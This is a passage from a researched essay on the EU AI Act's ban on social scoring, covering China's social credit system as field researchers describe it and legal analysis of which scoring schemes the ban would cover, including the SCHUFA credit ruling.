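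Several governments later passed or proposed laws against social scoring. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars state and local government bodies from using AI to give people social scores that lead to certain kinds of bad treatment. Its conditions about unrelated settings and disproportionate treatment closely follow the European text. The ban does not cover private companies, so in that respect it resembles the Commission's 2021 draft more than the final AI Act. Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 also prohibits classifying people over time by their social behaviour. In Brazil, the bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would bar public authorities from using a "universal" score to rank people for access to goods, services and public programmes, which is closer to the imagined Chinese score than anything in the European ban.

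None of these three texts cites a domestic case of social scoring, so a reader of the Texas law cannot tell which practice in Texas, if any, legislators wanted to stop. This omission alone proves little, because statutes rarely cite cases and the AI Act's articles don't either.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, has no list of banned practices. It places duties such as risk management on companies whose systems have a high impact on people's lives or rights. Korean officials who encountered a harmful score would have to rely on those duties or on other laws, such as the personal data law. They could not simply invoke a ban, but they also would not need to decide whether the score was "social".

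### "Banning thin air"

Some China specialists objected to the European ban soon after the Commission proposed it. In *China's digital paradox*, Brussee thought Western depictions of an AI-driven dystopia had apparently inspired the Commission. He wrote that the real system was fragmented and relied almost entirely on human work and simple digital tools. He also thought the focus on a mythical score harmed people in China by drawing attention away from more invasive projects such as Sharp Eyes, which aims at full video surveillance of important public spaces.

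He was blunter in MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong* (November 2022), saying that the EU was "essentially banning thin air". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, who had compiled a report on the subject for the US government, told the magazine that she had found no case in which data collection in China led to penalties without human intervention. The article argued that lawmakers should look at practices closer to home, such as the Amsterdam authorities' use of an algorithm to rank young people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods by their likelihood of becoming criminals.

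Brussee and Schaefer were right about the national score, but "thin air" goes too far as a description of the ban. That phrase would fit a law that prohibited only a single AI-computed score for the whole population. By November 2022 the governments had agreed to include private bodies, and the Amsterdam ranking shows that Europe had scores worth worrying about, though the ban's wording may not cover them.

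*The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a commentary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, responds to this criticism. It accepts that misconceptions about China are common and that no overall score decides how each citizen is treated, but argues that a general score would still be objectionable anywhere. Authoritarian leaders could add political criteria to it, for example by deducting points for "fake news". The state would have a reason to watch more and more of people's private lives. Even with safeguards, a government that rates its people as good or bad citizens treats them like children. Penalty points for dangerous driving raise these problems to a lesser degree because they concern one kind of behaviour.

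The commentary also holds that a general score could still emerge, either in China as the natural endpoint of its experiment or in the West. The prediction about China looks weak. According to Brussee, China's central authorities stated by 2019 that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and in December 2021 they further restricted the kinds of behaviour that could count. He also doubts that any government would want a score covering everything, since it would be too vague to be useful. For the West, the commentary mentions Peeple, a Canadian app that let users rate other people without their consent as friends, colleagues or romantic partners. Peeple shows that somebody outside China wanted to build such a thing, but public outrage forced the company to water it down even without a ban.

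A country can legislate against a practice before it causes harm. The Lithuanian Office of the Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson's *Living in a sci-fi scenario* makes this argument about social scoring, which it says does not exist in Lithuania and which people should discuss for that reason. Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human, but their lawmakers knew from cloned sheep which technique they wanted to stop. European lawmakers working on social scoring had a mistaken account of the Chinese example and several real examples at home that looked quite different from it.

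That difference matters more for the wording of the ban than for the decision to legislate. In October 2023, two months before the final negotiation, Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) reported that the French family benefits office scored claimants on hundreds of data points to decide whom to investigate. The organisation warned that neither the Commission's nor the Parliament's version of the ban would cover this practice.

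## What field research found in China

Courts, ministries and cities run China's social credit system separately. They keep their own records and decide, within national limits, whom to reward or punish. To find out what the system does, researchers have collected its rules, counted the people and firms on its lists, surveyed the public and visited cities that scored their residents.

MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* gives the most detailed count. It draws on 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, and about 1,000 more from selected cities. It also uses figures from 28 "model cities", which the government chose in 2018 and 2019 to test the system for the rest of the country.

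The system has four main parts. Commercial scores are separate from it.

| Part | Who is on it | Data | Who runs it | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company files and ratings | Registered firms, including foreign ones | Registrations, permits, penalties, other compliance records | National planning commission, sector regulators, local governments | More or fewer inspections, better or worse access to subsidies and fast procedures |
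| Court blacklist | People and firms that fail to obey judgments though able to | Court records | Courts | No flights, property purchases or private schooling for children |
| Sector blacklists | Mainly firms and their managers, also some private individuals | Serious offences in one field, such as tax or food safety | About 40 lists kept by different agencies | Exclusion from public contracts and funds, sometimes from a trade |
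| City points programmes | Residents, now mostly volunteers | Official records, voluntary work, donations | City governments | Small perks; in some early pilots also penalties |
| Commercial scores (separate) | Customers who sign up | Payments, purchases and similar data | Private companies | Loans, rentals without a deposit |

### Company files and ratings

The system began with a complaint about business, according to The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy. Huang Wenyun made educational toys that other firms kept copying, and in 1999 wrote to Premier Zhu Rongji to propose a national credit system. Zhu approved, and Huang paid for a research group that studied 17 American credit laws. Companies have remained the main target since.

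The authorities link each company's registration details, permits, penalties, irregularities and any blacklist entries to a single identification number. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that coordinates the system, limits these records to 13 kinds of information in its *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025 edition). Other agencies may add kinds only if a law or a central policy document allows it, though provinces and cities can extend the catalogue through local regulations.

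Companies have no single national score either. MERICS found that the province of Jiangsu and the city of Wuhan rated firms' environmental conduct very differently under similar guidelines. Some ratings also did little to distinguish between firms. In Zhejiang, a province with one of the most advanced rating systems, 90% of 531 listed companies were rated good or excellent and only six were rated poor. Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at the Free University of Berlin, told The Wire China that officials had built a time-consuming system to learn what they already knew, namely which firms paid their taxes and followed the rules.

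The central government now wants more uniform ratings. Under the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which the State Council's general office issued in March, the planning commission rates companies overall and sector regulators rate them within their own fields, normally from A to D. Regulators use the grades to decide how closely to supervise a firm and consider them when awarding subsidies. They may not use the grades to keep a firm out of a market or to cut public services it is legally entitled to. A firm can appeal against its grade. By the end of 2026, regulators must clean up ratings that local authorities introduced without following the national rules.

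The plan covers companies, not residents, and its twelve points do not mention AI. But according to the commentary published with the English translation, partly automated systems are likely to do some of the rating. If that happens, the finding that officials do most of the work by hand may soon be out of date for companies.

### The court blacklist

The Supreme People's Court introduced its public list of defaulters in 2013. By the end of 2018, courts had put a total of nearly 13 million individuals on it, just under 1% of China's population, according to official statistics in The Wire China.

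People on the list cannot travel by plane, buy property or send their children to private schools. The planning commission's *National Basic List of Punitive Measures for Dishonesty* (2025 edition) also excludes them from the civil service, jobs in state-owned firms and government procurement.

The list was meant to help creditors, who often could not collect their money even after winning in court. The Supreme People's Court says the system has helped recover 17.08 billion yuan (2.66 billion dollars) from defaulters. Brussee reports this figure in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* but warns that Chinese authorities regularly exaggerate the system's success.

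The penalties can be out of proportion to the debt. In Wuhan, a court barred someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, less than 100 dollars. Firms that had failed to pay small fines appeared on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions. Some public schools refused to admit children whose parents were on the list, which went beyond the list's official purpose. Some local governments broadcast defaulters' personal details, and developers built apps that showed whether a defaulter was nearby.

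### Sector blacklists

The 2025 catalogue includes about 40 other blacklists, on matters such as serious tax offences, unpaid wages of migrant workers, food safety, telephone fraud, misuse of public housing and evasion of military service. When an agency lists a company, it can also punish the company's legal representative and the managers responsible, so that they cannot start again under another name.

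A blacklist entry is supposed to have effects well beyond the agency that made it. The official principle is, "Once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere." Other agencies can exclude the offender from public money, tenders, bond issues or awards, but in practice they often did not know about the entry. According to MERICS, only 10 to 25% of the records on various sector blacklists reached the central databases.

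Courts and agencies in the 28 model cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. That percentage is rough, because the count mixes firms with people and leaves out relatives harmed by a listing, but it is still hard to reconcile with a system that grades everybody. Between 70 and 90% of the entries were for defying court judgments.

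MERICS also found vague grounds for blacklisting. In Ningbo, a company could go on the environmental blacklist if the media criticised it and it failed to correct the problem. It could also be listed for any violation that the environmental department "believes" should count, so companies could hardly know in advance which violations would.

### City points programmes

The city programmes come closest to the popular idea of a citizen score. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, ran its programme largely with pen and paper. Gan's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* follows Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a village there, whose files covered her cupboards and bed. She gave one villager two points for eight hours' work on a new basketball hoop and another 30 points for donating a television. Two parents with a son in the army received ten points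 each. Villagers lost points for littering or neglecting elderly parents. High scorers got more rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee.

In 2019 Bloomberg reporters looked at a larger programme in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai. Their account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China's trial program to rate citizens on public behavior*, describes a score named Osmanthus after a local flower. Every resident started with 100 points and could reach 200. The data came from about 20 government departments and included social security payments, education and marital status.

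Few of the dozens of people the reporters interviewed had heard of the scoring system. One woman who volunteered for about 24 hours a week learned from the reporters that she had 123 points. About one in eight of the 13 million people in the system had more than 100 points. Only 4,731 had fewer, and all of them had failed to repay loans or obey court rulings. More than 11 million people had exactly 100, so for most residents the score contained no information. Only 30 of the city's 70 departments sent data directly, partly because the others worried about sharing information when the law didn't require it.

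In a more troubling case from Yiwu, in Zhejiang province, a resident said that a bank had refused him a loan after a traffic officer took three points from his score for not giving way to pedestrians. This is one man's account, but critics of social scoring fear such cases, where a small offence in one area of life causes a loss in another.

By 2021, according to MERICS, participation in the model cities' programmes was voluntary, and a low score meant only the loss of minor rewards. Few residents took part. About 60,000 people had joined in Wuhu (1.5% of the population), while 210,059 had activated an account in Xiamen (5%) and almost 1.9 million in Hangzhou (15%). Even fewer used their accounts regularly. Each city had its own criteria, and most did not recognise points from elsewhere.

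The programmes used little data on everyday behaviour. Officials in Weihai decided to leave out jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees. Suzhou planned to work with gaming platforms to penalise people who played video games, but did not carry out the plan. Many cities managed their records with Excel or the messaging app WeChat.

Local officials had reasons to make these programmes look bigger than they were. The 28 model cities claimed to have collected 10 billion pieces of data by mid-2020, more than 70 per resident. MERICS found at most one or two pieces per resident that related to credit. Kostka examined 62 pilot projects and found that by 2022 only half were developed enough to track individuals as well as companies. She thinks many local governments mainly wanted to show their superiors that they were doing something.

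*Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, likewise attributes the variety of local schemes to rivalry between agencies and tension between central and local government. Practical obstacles mattered too. An official who collected data in Shandong told a state newspaper that many departments still kept records on paper and complained about having to type them into a computer.

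### Commercial scores and bank records

According to MERICS, the government excluded technology companies from the official system because it feared side effects and a public backlash. It still supported their private scores, of which Sesame Credit is the best known, and hired some of these companies to build data platforms for the official system.

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, also runs an ordinary register of loans and repayments. It recently relaxed the register's rules, promising to stop displaying overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026 (People's Bank of China, 2025). Borrowers did not have to apply. The register is more like credit reporting in other countries than a judgment of someone's character.

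### How the punitive pilots ended

Some early pilots did punish people for low scores. In 2010 Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began sorting residents into grades from A to D. Chinese state media criticised the scheme, and one newspaper compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation of China.

Rongcheng started a more elaborate scheme in 2014. Officials scored the city's 738,000 residents on 391 indicators. Under the 2019 standards, residents lost five points for jaywalking, ten for an extravagant wedding, and 50 for spreading negative information on WeChat. Residents with good grades received preferential treatment in public services, and those with bad grades could lose subsidies.

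Rongcheng was an exception, though foreign journalists often used it as their example of the whole system. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, told The Wire China that legal scholars and policymakers in China were "horrified" by Rongcheng's scheme, because much of the behaviour it punished was legal. Brussee thinks the objections convinced the central government that such schemes would harm its goals for the system.

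From 2019, the State Council issued guidance that limited which information could count and required a legal basis for penalties. Guidance issued in December 2020 allowed agencies to treat someone as severely untrustworthy only for a serious violation of the law that threatened health and safety, disrupted the market or breached a defence duty. That month, a deputy head of the planning commission admitted that some local authorities had punished people without proper legal grounds. Rongcheng made its programme voluntary and dropped the penalties for low scores.

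During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials in Hangzhou proposed to rate residents' health from 0 to 100. Residents would lose 1.5 points for drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol and three for smoking five cigarettes. The officials backed down after four days of public anger. Wang Lu, a former central bank official, complained in the magazine Caixin that local officials were using personal credit to deal with all their problems, and called the idea "a bullet running wild". So some Chinese officials did want a broad personal score, and other people in China, including scholars and former officials, helped stop them.

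### The rules since 2025

The current national policy is in the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which the Communist Party and the State Council issued in March 2025. Local authorities may still evaluate individuals, but only as a basis for rewards, and they may not use private information or data unrelated to credit. Any measure that takes away rights or adds duties needs a basis in a law or regulation. The document also includes a warning against overusing credit measures.

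The same document calls for new blacklists in the property market, on the internet, in the labour market and for long-term energy contracts. It also calls for credit records on people in professions such as law, medicine and education, and for closer supervision of livestreamers and people who publish independently online. So restrictions on scores have not led to fewer lists. The planning commission also concedes, in the State Council's English summary, that rules remain inconsistent and that agencies share too little information.

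The commission's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, which cover the removal of negative records, took effect on 1 April 2026. Under these rules, the national website Credit China normally does not publish minor offences. It shows moderate ones for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. An offender who has corrected the problem can apply for removal after the minimum period and should normally get a reply from the site within ten working days. The site generally no longer publishes individuals' negative records. The courts publish their own blacklist under separate rules, so debtors still face public exposure.

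China's social credit system still has no general law. The planning commission and the central bank published a draft in 2022, which Jeremy Daum of Yale University called a "Franken-Law" because it tried to join areas that had little to do with each other. Knowing whether someone repays a loan, for example, does little to predict whether they will wear a mask. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The Chinese legislature's *Legislative Work Plan for 2026*, as amended in April, does not list it among the bills for review or the preparatory projects, though the legislature can add others.

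Cities continue to pass their own rules. The *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulation* (2026), which a city in Liaoning province adopted in June, defines social credit as the degree to which people and organisations honestly meet their legal duties and agreements. This definition is narrower than a judgment of someone's whole character, but it covers almost any breach of a law or contract.

### What Chinese people think of it

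Surveys have found strong support for China's social credit systems. Between February and April 2018, Kostka surveyed 2,209 people aged 14 to 65, a sample representative of China's internet users by age, gender and region. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 80% approved of them, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents approved most, perhaps because they benefited most from perks such as rentals without a deposit.

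But only 7% of respondents knew that they were part of a local government pilot, although 43% lived in a place that had one. More than 80% used a commercial score. Since the survey asked about commercial and official systems together, many respondents may have been approving of Sesame Credit, a commercial system. Kostka also notes that people in an authoritarian country may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey, though half of her respondents approved strongly.

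In early 2020, Chuncheng Liu surveyed 1,173 urban adults about specific kinds of monitoring and punishment. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises the results. Three-quarters supported recording misbehaviour on trains, and 77% supported travel restrictions for people with poor records. Support was lower for monitoring protests and petitions (49%) and for keeping an offender's child out of private school (42%). Party members and people with relatives in government were less supportive than others, so fear or loyalty alone probably does not explain the high figures.

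An experiment by Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao suggests that support for the social credit system depends partly on what people know about it. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports that in 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three Chinese universities into four groups. One group received no extra information. A second read that the system helps maintain social order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver. A third read that it can serve repression, for instance by punishing someone who criticised the government. The fourth read both. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Information about repression lowered support by 12%, while information about social order did not raise it.

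The researchers also analysed 646 reports from three major state media outlets and found that only 2.8% contained anything negative. Just one sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression. Elite students do not represent the whole population, but the result is a good reason not to treat the 80% as informed consent. A survey by *China Youth Daily* also found anxiety, with 83.9% of respondents fearing that they might be on a blacklist without knowing it.

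### Blacklists as a political weapon

Local officials have used the system against people who had done nothing dishonest. In Inner Mongolia in 2020, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest against a curriculum taught in Mandarin. During the pandemic, officials in Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. Officials in other cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Chinese media criticised several of these decisions as arbitrary.

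Xu, Kostka and Cao found that at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners and protesters into their systems. SCCEI takes this as evidence that such repression is common, but MERICS holds that political surveillance is not generally the system's task. Both can be right, since officials may use the system for something other than its main purpose. The number of governments with such rules does not show how many people those governments punished.

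The deeper problem is that the system enforces all laws, including censorship laws, while Party organisations are exempt. Clement Yongxi Chen, a law lecturer at the Australian National University, argues that the system also punishes people for lacking "trustworthiness", a vague notion that the leadership can apply whenever convenient. The limits set since 2019 reduce that danger but offer little protection where the law itself is repressive. In the cases above, an official only had to threaten to put someone's name on a list, which required neither AI nor a score.

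### Police surveillance outside the system

Police and security agencies run most of China's extensive high-tech surveillance outside the social credit system. MERICS lists projects such as Skynet, Sharp Eyes, the Police Clouds and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region where the authorities closely monitor the Uighur minority. Camera coverage is almost nationwide, and the police have tested AI and large-scale data analysis in cities. These projects often operate covertly and beyond legal limits, whereas the authorities publish most social credit rules and many blacklists.

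The separation is not complete, because social credit agencies can use findings from other government monitoring, such as video inspections of restaurant kitchens. The *Los Angeles Times* article on Suzhou also states that social credit scores draw on public cameras and payment systems, but the Suzhou data it describes came from government departments. MERICS found little behavioural data in the city scores and concluded that the social credit system was the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects. A 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties also moved away from automation by calling for people to check evidence collected by machines.

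### What the popular picture got wrong and right

The popular picture was wrong about the national score, and most people in the pilot cities hardly noticed even the local points. This evidence is strongest for the years up to 2020, when the MERICS document collection ends. For later years, there is much more information about the rules than about how local officials apply them.

But the picture was right that Chinese authorities punish people in one area of life for what they did in another, and that the punishments are public and sometimes harm those people's children. It was also right that some officials wanted to grade ordinary behaviour, as Rongcheng did for several years. Corrections that call the system boring can make these practices sound harmless. When officials threatened a parent in Inner Mongolia with a blacklist, it made little difference to the parent that no algorithm was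 involved.

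## What the social scoring ban forbids

The Chinese schemes make good test cases for Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the clause that bans social scoring. The Act does not apply to a Chinese city that scores its own residents, but a European city, court or company could copy any of these schemes.

The clause covers anyone, public or private, who supplies or uses an AI system to evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It forbids this only if the resulting score leads to bad treatment, and that treatment occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, is unjustified, or is out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

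### An AI system

A paper ledger is clearly not an AI system, but ordinary software is harder to classify. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the ability to infer separates AI from such programs. A system has this ability if its developers used machine learning or encoded expert knowledge from which the system draws conclusions about new cases.

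Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four kinds of software that the Commission leaves out:

- tools that speed up established optimisation methods;
- databases that sort or filter records by set criteria;
- chess programs that judge positions without learning from experience;
- simple predictions, such as a future share price estimated from an average.

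Suppose a city's software deducts five points whenever an official records a case of jaywalking. The program only applies a rule that officials set, so it is probably not an AI system, though the European Commission does count expert systems as AI, and these also apply knowledge and rules supplied by human experts.

Credit scores raise a similar problem. Many lenders calculate them with logistic regression, which weighs factors such as income and past defaults to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. The Commission mentions this method in its passage on optimisation tools that are not AI. But it also gives fraud detection software trained on labelled transactions as an example of machine learning, and a regression trained on past borrowers works in much the same way.

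### People scored over time

The ban protects individuals and groups of people, not companies. Under the Guidelines, it covers a score for an organisation only if the score combines ratings of individuals and directly affects them. The European Commission gives the example of a school scored on its students' behaviour. A score that helps to divide a budget among towns is normally outside the ban, although it affects every resident indirectly.

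A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Sorting people by age or height counts as classification, even though it involves no judgment about them.

The phrase "over a certain period of time" is meant to exclude a single rating from one situation, such as a mark for one job interview. The Commission gives the example of an asylum authority that meets this condition by using a network of cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp over time to assess who might abscond.

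### Behaviour and characteristics

"Social behaviour" includes volunteering, attending cultural events, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. "Personal characteristics" include income, address, health and type of car. These characteristics may be known facts, inferences or predictions. For example, Genicot cites a 2013 study of how well people's Facebook likes predict their intelligence and sexual orientation. He mentions LenddoEFL, a company that uses personality and behaviour to produce credit scores for applicants with little or no credit history.

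Genicot concludes that almost any information about a person qualifies, and he finds it hard to imagine an AI score of an individual that would not be a "social score". Both a bank's credit score and a city's score for good citizenship fit the definition, so whether the ban applies has to depend on how somebody uses the score.

### A score that leads to bad treatment

The score must cause the treatment, but it need not be the only cause. If an official combines an AI score with a personal assessment, the ban can still apply as long as the score played a sufficiently important part in the decision. It can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. The ban also covers supplying a system that is capable of causing such treatment, even if nobody has suffered it yet.

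"Unfavourable" treatment means treating someone worse than others, for instance by singling them out for a fraud inspection, even if the inspection does them no particular harm. "Detrimental" treatment involves harm. Neither requires discrimination on a protected ground such as religion or ethnic origin.

The European Commission accepts that the ban may also cover rewards that disadvantage the people who don't get them, such as a city giving high scorers priority for housing, which makes everyone else wait longer. But the Commission would allow an online shop to give faster refunds to loyal customers who return few goods, because other customers can still use the standard process. The importance of the reward also seems to matter, although the Commission does not say how valuable a reward must be for the ban to apply.

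### Unrelated contexts

A tax authority may use AI to select tax returns for inspection based on income and property. According to the Guidelines, the authority breaks the ban if the system also uses taxpayers' social habits or internet connections. A life insurer breaks the ban if it sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. A job centre may score unemployed people on age and education, but not on marital status or addiction.

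In these examples, the European Commission considers whether the data have an apparent connection with the purpose of the score and what people could reasonably expect. But machine learning is useful largely because it finds connections that are not apparent. If people whose friends repay their loans are more likely to repay their own, then friendships are statistically related to credit. A judge would have to decide whether lenders should be allowed to use that connection, with little help from the word "unrelated".

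Other laws sometimes determine which contexts belong together. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to assess applicants on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and forbids them to take information from social networks. Where no such law exists, an authority has to decide for itself.

### Unjustified or disproportionate treatment

The other possible fault is that the treatment is too severe. An authority compares the consequences for the person with the gravity of their behaviour and considers whether the treatment serves a legitimate aim. The Commission gives the example of a public agency that profiles families to find children at risk. If the agency takes children away from parents who occasionally missed a doctor's appointment or received traffic fines, the treatment is disproportionate.

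Genicot observes that this wording suits penalties better than predictions. "Gravity" implies that the person did something wrong, as when a driver collects penalty points. Most AI scores estimate something unknown. A lender that considers how long applicants spend reading the terms and conditions is not punishing haste. It would probably argue that reading time helps to predict default and is only one of many factors. A court would then have to decide whether refusing a loan is proportionate to behaviour that nobody considers wrong.

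When a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) investigates a system, the provider and the deployer have to justify it. In the Commission's view, they must show that they used only data from a related context, that they collected the data lawfully, and that any bad treatment is justified and proportionate.

### The carve-out for lawful evaluation

Recital 31 of the Act's preamble states that the ban "should not affect lawful evaluation practices" that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it.

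The European Commission applies the carve-out for lawful practices to credit scores built from financial data, insurers that charge more when a device in the car records speeding, and police who score people on data from several contexts to investigate crimes. Each time, it adds that the data must be relevant or the treatment proportionate, so the carve-out mostly repeats the tests in the ban. The carve-out is also nearly circular, because a practice is exempt if it is lawful, and whether it is lawful depends partly on the ban.

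In the Commission's examples from refugee camps, a system that monitors people to predict who might abscond may fall under the ban, but one that uses records of their behaviour to help decide on resettlement does not, as long as the authorities follow migration law and treat people proportionately.

The preamble to the 2021 proposal described social scoring as scoring "for general purpose". Lawmakers removed those words, and Genicot points out that a score with one narrow purpose can now be illegal if its consequences are disproportionate.

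### Seven test cases

The table assumes that somebody runs each scheme in the EU today.

| Scheme | AI system? | Scores people over time? | Bad treatment because of the score? | Unrelated context or disproportionate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined Chinese national score | Yes | Yes | Yes: travel, loans, jobs | Both | Banned |
| Rongcheng's early pilot | Probably not: officials applied fixed points | Yes | Yes: lost subsidies | Probably both | Probably outside the ban |
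| Voluntary points programme | Usually not | Yes | Doubtful: small rewards only | Doubtful | Probably outside |
| Chinese court blacklist | No | Doubtful: entry follows a court case | Yes, but because of an unpaid judgment | Arguable for small debts | Outside |
| Chinese company rating | Possibly, as automation spreads | No: companies | Yes: more inspections | Irrelevant | Outside, with rare exceptions |
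| Bank's credit score | Often, but uncertain for simple statistics | Yes | Yes: refusal or higher interest | Not if the data are financial | Normally allowed |
| Ride-hailing driver rating | Not if it is a plain average | Yes | Often: fewer good jobs | Uncertain | Average outside, AI ranking uncertain |

The ban most clearly covers the imagined national score. The European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring include a similar system, in which people with lower scores pay more for loans and have trouble renting flats.

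Rongcheng's early pilot is the most awkward case. It meets almost every condition of the ban, yet the ban probably wouldn't cover it because officials wrote down the offences and applied fixed points. The ban would very probably have applied if the city had trained a model to estimate residents' trustworthiness from the same records, even though a resident who lost a subsidy for littering would be equally badly off.

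This gap exists because the Act regulates AI, and lawmakers left ordinary administration to other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. AI also makes it cheaper to score many people on many kinds of data. But as a result, the ban targets a tool more than the treatment that made people fear social scoring.

The court blacklist falls outside the ban for a different reason. Its travel restrictions follow from a court's finding, not from a score. They may be excessive for a small debt, but other law would have to correct that. If an AI system predicted who would ignore a future judgment and put those people on the list, the restrictions would follow from a prediction, and the ban might apply.

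The ban does not cover company ratings, even if AI produces them, because companies are not natural persons. It is uncertain whether the ban covers ratings that include managers' personal records and are then used to restrict those managers. Most sector blacklists would also fall outside the ban, since they mainly list firms and officials usually make the entries because of specific offences.

Whether the ban covers a voluntary points programme depends mainly on the value of the reward. A discount on a museum ticket hardly disadvantages people who don't take part, but priority for public housing might, and the ban could then apply if an AI system calculated the score.

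Whether the ban covers a credit score depends on the data behind the score and how the score is used. A bank can refuse a loan because of the applicant's income and debts. If an employer buys the same score and rejects a job applicant because of it, the context has changed and the ban may apply.

According to the Guidelines, the ban does not cover a driver rating that only averages passengers' stars. A platform might instead combine the stars with other information and use AI to decide who gets the best-paid trips. It can argue that this rewards good drivers, but good trips are scarce, so lower-rated drivers get the worse ones. If all the data comes from the same work, the dispute would be about whether that treatment is proportionate. A slightly worse choice of trips might be acceptable, but suddenly losing all work over a few poor ratings might not be.

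Most of the real Chinese system would be legal under this clause, because it rates companies, enforces judgments or uses little or no AI. The points programmes for individuals could become illegal if cities replaced their fixed rules with machine learning.

### Nearly everything or nearly nothing

There is a serious argument that the clause does not identify any recognisable class of practices. "Social behaviour" could cover almost everything people do. Scores usually help distribute something scarce, such as loans, university places or good taxi jobs, so someone always loses out. Whether two contexts are related is a matter of degree, and whether treatment is proportionate depends even more on judgment. The exemption for lawful practices does not help determine which practices are lawful.

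Depending on how broadly it is read, the ban could threaten many ordinary scores as soon as their users added AI, or affect only a few extreme systems. Removing the word "trustworthiness" from the draft arguably made the ban's scope less clear, because the word, though vague, at least directed the ban at scores that judge people's morals. On this argument, courts should read the ban narrowly and leave most scoring to ordinary regulation.

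Genicot accepts that the definition of a social score covers practically every AI score of an individual, but he welcomes this breadth. He distinguishes the design of a score (what goes into it and what it measures) from its use. In his view, a score becomes "social" through its use, whatever its designers intended, so the same score can be lawful in one setting and illegal in another.

Credit scores have what the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls "off-label" uses. Agencies in the United States, Canada and Britain originally produced the scores for banks, but landlords later used them to choose tenants, employers to choose staff, and car insurers to set premiums. The European ban could cover these uses, whereas a ban limited to systems designed to judge people's morals would miss them, because nobody designed credit scores for that purpose.

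So both sides read the text in much the same way. They disagree about whether the ban should be vague, so that courts can apply it to unexpected abuses, or narrow, so that companies and officials know in advance what they may do.

### The older ban on automated decisions

Genicot supports his view with an older ban that also depends on how people use a score. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that used doctors' certificates and details such as parents' occupations to identify children at risk. It relied on traditional statistics, not AI. The system was more likely to flag children from poor families, and a flagged child could face compulsory referral to a special education programme.

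Criticism of GAMIN contributed to a French law of 6 January 1978. The law barred any public or private decision that involved assessing human behaviour from being based solely on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. In the 1980s the French data protection authority questioned whether lenders' credit scores complied with this rule. The rule inspired Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, and then Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018.

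An analysis on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights, usually by letting them ask for human intervention and contest the result.

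In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her that her score was 85.96% but cited business secrecy and would not explain in detail how it had calculated the figure. Her case against the state of Hesse reached a court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

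SCHUFA lends no money, so it could say that it had made no decision about her, and the lender could say that it had not produced the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court of Justice's answer that treating the score as only a preparatory step would risk circumventing Article 22. According to the German court, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

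Genicot compares social scoring to the SCHUFA score, which can be a "decision" when a bank follows it almost automatically, but not when the bank treats it as one factor among many. Similarly, a score can be "social" or not depending on how someone uses it. The AI Act's wording is even more flexible, because the score must lead to the treatment but need not do so alone.

The two bans overlap only partly. Article 22 can apply to scores that don't use AI, such as a points programme run by simple software, if the decisions are fully automatic. The social scoring ban can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Genicot also thought the AI Act covered only systems that adapt after deployment, which would exclude many scores. The European Commission's reading of the definition does not require adaptation.

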